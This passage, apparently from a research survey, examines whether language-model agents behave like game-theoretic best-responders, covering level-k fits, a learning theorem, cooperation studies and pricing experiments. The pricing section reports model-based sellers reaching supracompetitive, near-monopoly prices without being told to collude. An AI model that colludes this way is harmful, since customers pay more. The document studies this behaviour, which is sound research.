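The last three models in the table reason at length before answering, and Kader and Lee conclude that such models are the deeper strategists. Their conclusion fits the two-person guessing game well, but the estimates vary too much between games to measure a stable ability. Claude 4 Sonnet's estimate goes from 4.00 in one game to 0.00 in another, and the estimate for people goes from 0.00 to 3.14. Some estimates are also very uncertain, such as Claude 4 Sonnet's 4.00, which has a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 4.23.

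When the target is four-thirds of the average, the same reasoning raises guesses from 50 to 66.7 and eventually to the equilibrium of 100. The models answered questions about the rules and best responses correctly, yet five of the six showed no depth of reasoning. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training text mostly covers versions in which guesses go down. People's estimated depth was also low in this version, so unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation, but o1-preview's fell steeply, from 4.42 to 0.95, after a small change in the rules.

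Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (2025), combined noise with limited reasoning depth. Levels follow a Poisson distribution, and a level-$k$ player responds with precision $\gamma k$, so deeper players are also less noisy. They ran 22 models 30 times each on 13 games, with prompts that mostly told the model to maximise its number from the payoff table. OpenAI's o1 had the greatest depth in the baseline competitive game, at 4.74, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in several cooperative games.

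Many of these depths have little meaning. If $\gamma$ is zero, players at every level choose at random, so all values of $\tau$ fit equally well. GLM-4's estimated $\gamma$ is zero in 12 of the 13 games, yet Jia and colleagues report depths between 0.17 and 1.49 for it in those games. In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, o1, Gemini 2.0 and o3-mini have the same precision and the same near-perfect fit, which in this framework implies that all three almost always defected. Yet their reported depths are 0.14, 2.46 and 3.35. A depth of 0.14 would put 87 percent of play at level 0, where choices are random, which is incompatible with such a close fit.

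Jia and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found that o1 usually looked for the action with the best worst-case outcome, which does not require working out what the opponent expects. A model that follows a simple cautious rule can therefore still have a high fitted depth. They suggest that DeepSeek-R1 did well in cooperative games and dilemmas because its training favoured mutual benefit. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a player with greater fitted depth defects more.

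In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to the play of six language models in 15 two-player games of 30 rounds each. Average reasoning levels were low, from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k model and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy model. Showing the language models the history of play raised the estimated level for all six, while letting them first talk to an adviser, played by a copy of the same model, lowered it for five.

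Liu and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have made play more cooperative. But the levels are best responses in a single round, and the models knew they were playing 30, so cooperation that makes sense for its benefits in later rounds would be classified as shallow reasoning. A model's level hardly changed with its opponent, which Liu and colleagues also take as a sign of robustness, but in the baseline condition the model had no information about its opponent.

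### Reasoning or recognition

A fitted level might reflect reasoning about the game or a familiar answer to a familiar kind of game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that models recognise the kind of game and give the familiar answer. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in the two-thirds guessing game and a ten-round public goods game. In the guessing game, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread over several levels. Adding noise by raising the temperature widened the clusters but did not reproduce the human mix of levels.

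The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is about 0.3 of a step from level 0 to level 1 if the player starts from the middle of the range, but two full steps ($100 \times 2/3 \times 2/3$) if the player starts from the top. The depth a researcher infers therefore depends on the starting point they assume.

In the public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length. But it cut its contribution in a known final round at only one temperature. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game and keeps to one level of contribution, without working backwards from the end.

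The results fit that account, but they also fit others. For example, a model that gave weight to the other players' earnings could also contribute steadily. "Level-k" is a doubtful name for this behaviour, because contributing is a dominated action, so players at every level above 0 should contribute nothing. Teo tested only one family of fairly small models and cites another benchmark in which larger models do defect in the last round.

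Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tried to rule out recognition by changing the games. In their version of the money request game, players ask for 50 to 70 and get the largest bonus for asking for exactly two less than the opponent, so the published answer is wrong. They also built a game for five players in a ring. Each player chooses a number from 1 to 20, with a large bonus for choosing exactly 3 below one neighbour and a smaller one for exactly 7 above the other. Starting from 20, players at successive levels of reasoning choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, so a model cannot find the sequence by subtracting the same number each time.

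Zhang and Sarkar tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek chose the exact best response in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game, over target depths from 1 to 10. Sonnet did so in 41 to 54 percent, but it was within one level at least 91 percent of the time. Its individual best responses were usually right, but it took too few steps. Sonnet's shortfall began around when they switched from describing the opponent in words to giving its level as a number, so it may have interpreted the two descriptions differently.

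This is good evidence that recent models can carry out long chains of best responses in unfamiliar games. When such a model plays at a shallow level, it can probably take further steps. It may be predicting that its opponent will play at a shallow level, or it may not attempt the calculation unless the prompt calls for it. Zhang and Sarkar supplied the opponent's depth, so these trials do not show what depth a model would predict by itself.

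In other trials, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 earlier moves. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent in the money request game but fell below 3 percent in a bargaining game. In the bargaining game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. Both receive their demands if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise, the player who demanded less gets 80 percent of that demand and the other gets nothing. Players at levels 0, 1 and 2 demand 20, 19 and 18, respectively.

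The scoring may account for much of the fall, which looks like a failure of strategic inference. Zhang and Sarkar added noise to the opponent's moves but still accepted only the best response to a noiseless opponent. Under their sampling formula, even at the lowest noise setting, a level-1 opponent demands 19 in only about 41 percent of rounds and otherwise usually demands a little less. Against that opponent, the accepted answer of 18 earns about 5.9 points on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that best-responded to the opponent's actual play would be marked wrong.

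### Can these models fit anything?

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any pattern of choices after the fact. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can match any behaviour in a single game if the analyst is free to choose the distribution of the noise. The logit formula yields the one-half bound because it removes most of that freedom. Liu and colleagues' level-k version restores some of it by giving each level its own weight and error rate. Unless the error rate is capped, the analyst can reproduce 90 percent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by assuming a level-1 player who errs 90 percent of the time.

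Researchers can also add simple rules to level-0 play. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) studied people playing unfamiliar games with three actions per player. Their level-0 players mix random choice with rules such as picking the action with the best worst case, the fairest possible outcome or the largest possible joint payoff. Adding these rules accounted for most of the improvement in fit, and the choice of strategic model mattered less. In the prisoner's dilemma, the joint-payoff rule favours cooperation, so giving it enough weight can produce majority cooperation. But that cooperation comes from a rule that ignores the other player's likely move, not from best-responding.

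Zhang and Sarkar address part of this problem by choosing games in which every level up to some maximum takes a different action, a condition they call level-k distinguishability. Some games used in earlier work fail this condition. For example, in one kind of game, two players divide a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If level 0 claims a bundle $s$, level 1 claims everything else, and level 2 claims what level 1 leaves, which is $s$ again, so levels 0 and 2 look the same. In a game that meets the condition, a prediction about depth can turn out to be wrong, especially if the researcher estimates the depth in one game and uses it to predict choices in another. Kader and Lee's estimates suggest that many such predictions would be wrong.

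A one-shot prisoner's dilemma cannot show how deeply a player reasons beyond the first step, however well it is designed, because cooperation is dominated and every level above 0 therefore defects. Choices in it can still count against the best-response model, since neither noise nor limited reasoning depth, in its standard form, can explain an agent that cooperates more than half the time. To keep the model for such an agent, an analyst has to change what the agent maximises, for instance by including the other player's payoff, or suppose that it expects the other player's choice to vary with its own.

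## Do agents that learn about each other end up in Nash equilibrium?

Quantal response and level-k reasoning describe a player who acts on whatever forecast it has of its opponent. In a repeated game, the player can improve that forecast by observing the opponent. If agents learn to forecast one another well and respond well to those forecasts, their play should end up close to a Nash equilibrium, even if it starts far from one. Kang proves a version of this for agents meant to resemble language models. This result, which builds on three decades of work on idealised learners, is the strongest theoretical case for calling language-model agents approximate best-responders.

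### Learning in the older theory

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start a repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies and always play an exact best response to those beliefs. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that predicted what happened. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to something that can actually occur. They proved that the players then learn to predict accurately how the game will actually be played, and that play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

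Two learners may be able to predict each other even though their moves change as they learn. A learner's strategy for the repeated game already specifies how it will react to new evidence, so the strategy itself stays fixed.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the assumption is very hard to satisfy. If players must predict and best-respond after every possible history, including those that never occur, often none of the strategies they can learn is optimal. Thomas Norman's 2022 fix requires players to predict and respond well only along the history that does occur.

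The repair does not work for a class that Norman calls MM* games. Whether a game is MM* depends on two payoffs for each player. The first is the lowest payoff the opponents can force on a player who best-responds to them. The second is the highest payoff the player can secure by committing to a single action and letting the opponents best-respond to it. The game is MM* if the second payoff is smaller than the first for every player. In matching pennies, with 1 point for the winner and 0 for the loser, an opponent who randomises holds a player to one half, but a player who commits to heads or tails gets 0. Matching pennies is therefore an MM* game, and so is rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma both payoffs are 1, so the game is not MM* and the theory applies.

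### How a sampling agent comes to best-respond

Kang's agent follows a rule called posterior-sampling best response. In each round, it draws a single guess about its opponent's strategy, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and plans its best reply to that guess over the whole future. Kang supports this looser rule by citing experiments in which models' decisions did not fit the probabilities they stated.

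Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier and a continuation probability of 0.8, and believes its opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. A sampling agent draws one of these strategies at random and best-responds to it, so it cooperates if it draws grim trigger and defects if it draws constant defection. An exact best-responder compares average payoffs across both possibilities. Cooperating in the first round and then adapting earns 10 points against grim trigger and 4 against a constant defector, an average of 7. Defecting throughout earns 7 and 5, an average of 6. The exact best-responder therefore always cooperates in the first round, while the sampling agent makes the worse choice half the time.

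Kang limits how much this can cost. Let $p(g)$ be the probability the agent gives to candidate strategy $g$. On a scale where average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent's expected loss by its own beliefs is at most

$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2 ,$$

which is the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs differ. One draw can be thought of as the agent's guess and the other as the opponent's real strategy. When they match, the agent's reply is optimal, and when they differ it loses at most 1. With two equally likely candidates, $D$ is 0.5. With odds of 99 to 1, it is about 0.02.

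The agent then narrows its beliefs through experience. In the example, one round is enough because grim trigger opens with cooperation and a constant defector does not. The agent need not identify the opponent's strategy exactly, since it can safely confuse two candidates if every plan earns the same against both from that point on. If the candidates that would change some plan's payoff have total probability $\beta$, the loss is at most $2\beta$, which goes to zero as evidence accumulates.

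The agent's replies are then nearly optimal given its forecast, and by the older theory its forecast is nearly correct along the actual history. Kang combines these two results to show that, for any $\varepsilon$, play eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the play that some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game would produce. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

### What the theorem assumes

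Besides excluding MM* games, Kang assumes an endless game in which every player sees all past actions. The agent chooses from a finite list of candidates for the opponent's strategy, which includes the true one, and it carries out the plans it selects. In an extension, agents don't know their own payoffs, so they also draw a guess about their payoff table.

The most restrictive assumption is that experience eventually rules out every candidate strategy that would call for a different reply. A partner that has cooperated in every round so far may be playing grim trigger, or it may be an unconditional cooperator. The two behave identically until someone defects, so an agent that keeps cooperating never finds out which it faces. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect. If the agent gives that possibility a probability of 10 percent, and each round draws a fresh guess from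 its beliefs and best-responds to it, it has a 65 percent chance of defecting at least once within ten rounds. A grim-trigger partner would then defect in every later round. An exact best-responder with the same beliefs would keep cooperating, because at a continuation probability of 0.8 cooperating earns an expected 10 points and defecting only 7.8.

Kang avoids the problem by leaving unconditional cooperation off the lists used to verify the assumption. This is a large omission for a theory of language models, because two of the models that Akata and colleagues tested cooperated in every round with every partner. An agent that meets other language models therefore has good reason to consider that its partner will always cooperate.

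Kang checks the assumption for lists of eight simple strategies and an opponent that follows one of them. When two sampling agents play each other, each faces an opponent that updates its beliefs and draws guesses, and no strategy on the list does this. The theorem would still apply if the list were rich enough, but the check does not cover this case.

It is also unclear whether language models behave like the agent in the theorem, which learns about the other agents and then acts on its guess about them. Kang cites research suggesting that models learn from the examples in a prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires. There is less evidence that they act on their guesses as the theorem requires, as the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Fan and colleagues' ring-network game show. Newer models handle long chains of best responses much better when asked to, but they may not play that way by default.

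### Agents that look one round ahead

Kang proves a weaker result for agents that forecast only the opponent's next move and choose the best reply for that round alone. Under similar learning conditions, these agents come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the stage game, which is a single round treated as a complete game. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect from the start, however likely further rounds are, because defection is the best single-round reply to any forecast.

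The result also covers an idealised form of Akata and colleagues' social chain-of-thought prompt, in which every player predicts the opponent's move and replies to it. Real models can depart from this ideal. When Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 the prompt in a prisoner's dilemma with human partners, mutual cooperation rose slightly, whereas an agent that played the best single-round reply to each prediction would never have cooperated.

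### Five games with Qwen

Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, play five games against a copy of itself. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. The other three were a promotion game, the Samaritan game and the lemons game. In the promotion game, two brands do best by taking turns to cut prices. In the Samaritan game, a helper always gains by helping, which tempts the recipient to shirk. In the lemons game, a seller is tempted to pass off poor goods as good ones to a trusting buyer. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran 20 matches per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

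Under the direct rule, the model chose an action with its built-in reasoning switched off. Under the predict-first rule, it predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. Under the sampling rule, it named the strategy it thought the other player was following. One score counted any action pair that belonged to either a stage-game equilibrium or the cooperative equilibrium Kang chose. A stricter score counted only pairs that belonged to the cooperative equilibrium. For this stricter test, the prompt included a description of the cooperative strategy and an instruction to "strongly expect" it from the other player. The table gives the range of scores across the five games.

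| | Direct | Predict first | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in lemons, 100% elsewhere | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

Kang concludes that looking one round ahead is enough to reach some equilibrium, while sustaining cooperation takes reasoning about the opponent's whole strategy. The scores fit this, but the model did little of the reasoning under the sampling rule. It only labelled the opponent's strategy, and ordinary code then simulated the possible replies and chose the action. Code also learned the payoffs when they weren't given. Since the prompt had already named the strategy to expect, a model that copied the name would probably have scored about as well. No condition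 let the model reason freely and then choose for itself, which is how people normally use such models.

Short-sightedness also cannot explain all the zeros. Kang's calculations confirm that in Battle of the Sexes, every move on the cooperative path is the best reply within its round, so an agent that looked one round ahead and believed the prompt would have followed the path. Under both simpler rules, the model coordinated with its copy every time but never on the path named in the prompt, so it must have disregarded the stated expectation or failed to act on it.

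### One game, many equilibria

Even if the theorem applied fully, it would not determine what the agents end up doing. In the open-ended prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cooperating against grim trigger is at least as good as defecting now when $\delta$, the probability of another round, is at least one half. Waiting to defect later does not help, because the game ahead is the same after every cooperative round. The punishment is also credible, because neither player gains by cooperating once both expect permanent defection. Permanent cooperation backed by permanent punishment is therefore an equilibrium when $\delta$ is at least one half. Permanent defection is an equilibrium for every value of $\delta$, because cooperating against a constant defector loses a point and changes nothing afterwards.

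The game has many other Nash equilibria. For example, the players could take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, and switch to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 3 in the next round, and so on, which is worth $3\delta/(1-\delta^2)$. Defecting instead earns 1 in every round, which is worth $1/(1-\delta)$. Complying is at least as good when $3\delta \ge 1 + \delta$, so the threshold is again one half. With $\delta = 0.8$ for both players, permanent cooperation earns each player 10 points, taking turns earns 8.3 for the player who defects first and 6.7 for the other, and permanent defection earns 5 each. All three are Nash equilibria at this same level of patience.

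The sampling agents from the earlier example can reach either extreme, depending on chance in the first round. Each expects grim trigger or constant defection with equal probability, so each cooperates in the first round half the time. In a quarter of pairs both cooperate, each concludes that the other is playing grim trigger, and they keep cooperating, earning 2 points a round. In the remaining pairs at least one defects, and both defect from then on, earning 1 point a round. From the second round on, every agent is best-responding to a correct forecast.

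More pairs would have cooperated if the agents had started out more confident that their partner was playing grim trigger. The prompt supplied that confidence in Kang's experiments, and a shared norm might do so in a group. The best-response model takes these starting expectations as given, so it can be correct about a pair of agents and still fail to predict whether they cooperate.

### Pricing agents

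Which equilibrium the agents reach matters in practice when algorithms set prices. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and customers favour the cheaper seller. If the goods are identical and the cheapest seller serves everyone, the stage-game equilibrium price equals marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. If the goods differ, that price is somewhat higher. Economists call prices above the stage-game equilibrium supracompetitive. In a repeated market, such prices can be an equilibrium, much as cooperation can be in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but customers pay more as a result.

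Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can reach such prices without being told to collude. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action. After long training, the programs responded to a rival's price cut with several periods of low prices and then gradually raised them again.

Language models do not need long training to reach supracompetitive prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two model-based agents in a similar market. Each saw all past prices and its own sales but did not know the demand function. Fish and colleagues prompted each agent in everyday language to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that its competitor was also a computer. The agents quickly arrived at such prices, and did so again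 when the experiment was repeated with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

Small changes in the prompt altered the outcome. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both, but they were higher under the first, where profits came close to those of a monopolist.

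Fish and colleagues also found that agents wrote more about avoiding price wars under the prompt that led to higher prices. To test whether this reasoning affected the prices, they reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with notes from other runs containing advice to avoid a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the replacement. The price histories also fit a pattern of reward and punishment, in which an agent responds to a rival's low price with low prices of its own, and this response fades over several periods.

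This is good evidence that the agents take future reactions into account, as a best-responder in a repeated game would. It does not show that they reached an equilibrium, where neither could earn more by changing only its own strategy. An agent can keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war, even if its rival would not retaliate, and this mistake can persist as long as neither agent cuts its price.

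*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents acting as firms divided the market between them when choosing quantities of several goods.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, who are most tempted to undercut each other because the cheaper seller takes the whole market. They first paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with themselves. After ten million periods, prices had settled near marginal cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. Algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned reached that level within 10,000 periods when paired with each other. Pairings of algorithms that learned only from their own results typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods.

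With language models, the outcome depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected them to the market. Models that posted one price every period, after reading the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that read a summary and gave a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

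Forecasting the opponent may have contributed little to the competitive result, even though that result appears to support Nash equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues could explain it with a simple search rule that mostly keeps its previous mix of prices, shifts weight towards prices that recently made money and rarely tries higher ones. Two copies of this rule drift down to the equilibrium price without representing each other's strategies. Reaching an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence about how an agent got there.

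Some markets did not settle on one price. When a model that read the full record competed with one that could not see its rival's price, the first often kept its price high while the second learned to price just below it. Occasionally the first cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above marginal cost throughout. Bichler and colleagues argue that researchers should study such cycles directly because they need not correspond to any stationary equilibrium.

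### Equilibrium among prompts

A seller that uses a language model chooses the model's instructions and leaves the prices to the model. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, builds a theory around this division. Each player picks a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt into a probability distribution over actions. If $U_i(x, y)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff when the players choose prompts $x$ and $y$, a pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium when

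$$U_1(x^*, y^*) \ge U_1(x, y^*) \quad\text{and}\quad U_2(x^*, y^*) \ge U_2(x^*, y)$$

for every other available $x$ and $y$. With finitely many prompts, an equilibrium always exists if players may choose prompts at random. This is Nash's theorem applied to a game whose actions are prompts. Zhu also shows that, against a fixed opponent, a player limited to prompts can never do better than one who can pick any distribution over actions, since some distributions may be out of reach of every prompt.

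Suppose two people each send a model to play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each chooses between a prompt that makes the model cooperate 90 percent of the time and one that makes it cooperate 10 percent of the time. A player whose model cooperates with probability $p$, against one that cooperates with probability $q$, earns $1 - p + 2q$ points on average. Switching to the less cooperative prompt gains 0.8 points whatever the other person does, so both choose it and earn 1.1 each. They would have earned 1.9 each if both had chosen the other prompt. Neither can gain by switching prompts alone, so their models still cooperate 10 percent of the time, although a player who could choose actions directly would never cooperate.

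Zhu's rock-paper-scissors example is less successful. Zhu presents a pair of prompts as an equilibrium even though the resulting play is not uniformly random. But under the stated distributions, every pair of prompts has an expected payoff of zero, so the pair is an equilibrium only because switching prompts never changes the expected payoff. Zhu prints different payoffs, under which the second player would gain by switching.

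The framework treats the person who writes a model's instructions, rather than the model, as the best-responder. A model with a fixed tendency to cooperate, or to keep prices high, could then be part of an equilibrium without maximising anything itself. In the market that Fish and colleagues studied, both sellers earned more when both used the prompt that stressed long-term profit. That pair of prompts is an equilibrium only if neither seller would earn more by switching to the other prompt while its rival did not.

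## When do language models choose the action that pays them most?

Zhu's framework takes as given how a model will play under each prompt. Two large studies from 2026 measured this and got seemingly opposite results. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect almost every time in one-shot social dilemmas. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found models that cooperated about 70 percent of the time. Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The studies used different games and instructions.

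### Defection in one-shot games

Tewolde and colleagues used four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier, the traveler's dilemma, and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that many points. If they differ, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. When the opponent's number is above 2, a player earns the most by naming one less. Players who follow this reasoning to the end both name 2 and earn 2 points each, although they could have earned 5 each by both naming 5. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a second player, who cannot see that decision, decides whether to share the returns. Keeping the returns always pays the second player more, so an investor who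 expects the second player to keep them does not invest.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. In every prompt, Tewolde and colleagues told the model to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions neutrally, as A0 and A1. The model gave a probability for each action, and a program then drew an action using those probabilities. They ran every pairing or trio of models three times in each game, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

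In the unmodified games, the five recent models almost always chose the selfish action, in most cases 100 percent of the time. Only a few of their answers, all from Gemini with reasoning, mentioned trust or the group's welfare. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its endowment about 80 percent of the time. It sometimes identified one action as dominant but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

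*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, and found the same pattern. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, unless the prompt signalled that the players were similar.

Some of older models' cooperation in real dilemmas was probably error, so it doesn't show that they were kinder. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 percent of the time in the harmony game, where cooperating gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If these models often missed the action with the higher payoff even when it was also the cooperative one, they probably missed it in real dilemmas too, where that action is to defect. Newer models may defect more partly because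 they are better at spotting a dominant action.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around each game in four ways, which they call mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round, and they see one another's recent moves. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's past play. Under mediation, a player can let a mediator choose its action, and the mediator's plan is public. Under contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each player does. The experimenters' code makes these payments, so a player cannot break a contract it has signed.

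Mediation and contracts are easiest to understand in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player does not delegate, delegating and defecting earn the same amount. A player therefore never earns less by delegating.

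Now suppose a contract entitles anyone who cooperates to 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each keeps 2. If only one does, the cooperator gets $0 + 2 = 2$ and the defector gets $3 - 2 = 1$. If neither does, each gets 1. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the dominant action.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of the original one-shot game, and let $a$ be a combination of actions that every player prefers, so that

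$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad \text{for every player } i .$$

Each mechanism then has an equilibrium in which every player earns $u_i(a)$. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain best responses from every point the game could reach, so nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. The proof uses variants of grim trigger in which everyone plays their part in $a$, and if anyone deviates, the players return to $s^*$. The repetition and reputation mechanisms also require a high enough chance of further rounds. Reputation requires long records as well, including whom past partners had met, because otherwise a player who justly defected against a cheat would look like a cheat.

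The theorem proves only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, provided that players also refuse to sign any contract. The theorem therefore left open whether models would cooperate, and in practice the level of cooperation varied widely. The table gives the average payoff over the four games, scaled so that 0 percent is what players earn if all defect and 100 percent is what they earn if all cooperate. The right-hand column gives the result after a simulated selection process, explained below.

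| | Equal mix of the six models | After selection on payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Each model designed a mediator or contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and they played under the winner. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did. The trust game was harder, and every model except Claude proposed a working contract in only 50 to 67 percent of cases.

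This is the best evidence so far that the best-response model is useful to people who design the rules under which agents meet. A designer who assumed that every agent would maximise its points would have correctly predicted defection in the games without added mechanisms. The same assumption would have led the designer to look for mechanisms that make cooperation a best response, and such mechanisms worked. A second model, GPT-5.2, classified the agents' written reasons. The most common reasons for cooperating under the mechanisms were the agent's own payoff and equilibrium play, while conformity to a social norm almost never appeared. The prompt had set the models' own points as the goal, so the finding is about agents with that instruction.

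The designer would not have predicted the differences between mechanisms, since the theorem does not distinguish between them. One plausible reason for the ranking is that the mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to guess about the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good contract makes cooperation the best choice against any opponent, and a good mediator makes delegating safe. With repetition, an agent has to expect reciprocity, and with reputation, it has to interpret a stranger's record. The models interpreted these records badly, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

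Changing the chance of another round also tests whether the models best-respond. Under repetition, their earnings in the prisoner's dilemma hardly varied between probabilities of 70, 80 and 90 percent. This is consistent with theory, because cooperation can become a best response at 50 percent, which is below all three. But under the simpler reputation system, average earnings fell from 1.54 points to 1.41 and then 1.32 as further rounds became more likely. A good reputation should be more valuable when more rounds are expected, so the models' behaviour went against the incentive.

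### What selection on payoff does

The selection process imitates a world in which users drop models that earn little. All six models start with equal shares of a population. At each of 1,000 steps, the share $x_m$ of model $m$ changes according to its average payoff $u_m$ against the current mix:

$$x_m^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_m\, e^{0.1\,u_m}}{\sum_k x_k\, e^{0.1\,u_k}} .$$

In the bare games, selection removes cooperation. GPT-4o loses points to the defectors and its share shrinks, which leaves the defectors with no cooperator to exploit. When the games are repeated, selection favours cooperation instead. In the repeated public goods game, each player earns 1.5 points a round if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone free-rides. Models averaged 1.17 points in the equal mix and 1.50 in the selected population. GPT-5.2, which often contributed nothing in the first round, earned about as much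 as the average model in the equal mix. It would have earned only 1.29 against the selected population, which was made up of models that cooperated well with each other.

This process changes only the proportions of six fixed models, none of which learns anything. When the agents change, the result can depend on the model they are built on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a donor game, where they could give up resources to benefit another player. After each of ten generations, the half that had earned more survived and advised newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some of the change might come from a tendency in how models rewrite strategies rather than from selection.

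### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play, and labelled the actions with neutral letters. It did not give the model a goal.

The models behaved similarly in games of competition and coordination. Affonso's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Affonso concludes that models from all developers approximate the theoretical benchmarks, including equilibrium play in matching pennies and truthful bidding in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

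Models can agree with each other without being close to a best response, though, because they can share a mistake. Affonso shuffled the order of the options in every round, so a model that always picked the first one would appear to randomise perfectly, as Gemma 4 did in Foster's experiment. Affonso's benchmark for the money request game also looks wrong. In this version, two players each ask for 11 to 20 dollars, and if the requests add up to more than 20, only the lower one is paid. Affonso gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but two requests of at least 11 always add up to more than 20, so a player facing a request of 15 does better by asking for 14.

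Cooperation rates varied far more. Averaged over ten games, they ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The table shows how rates differed within three developers' model families.

| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
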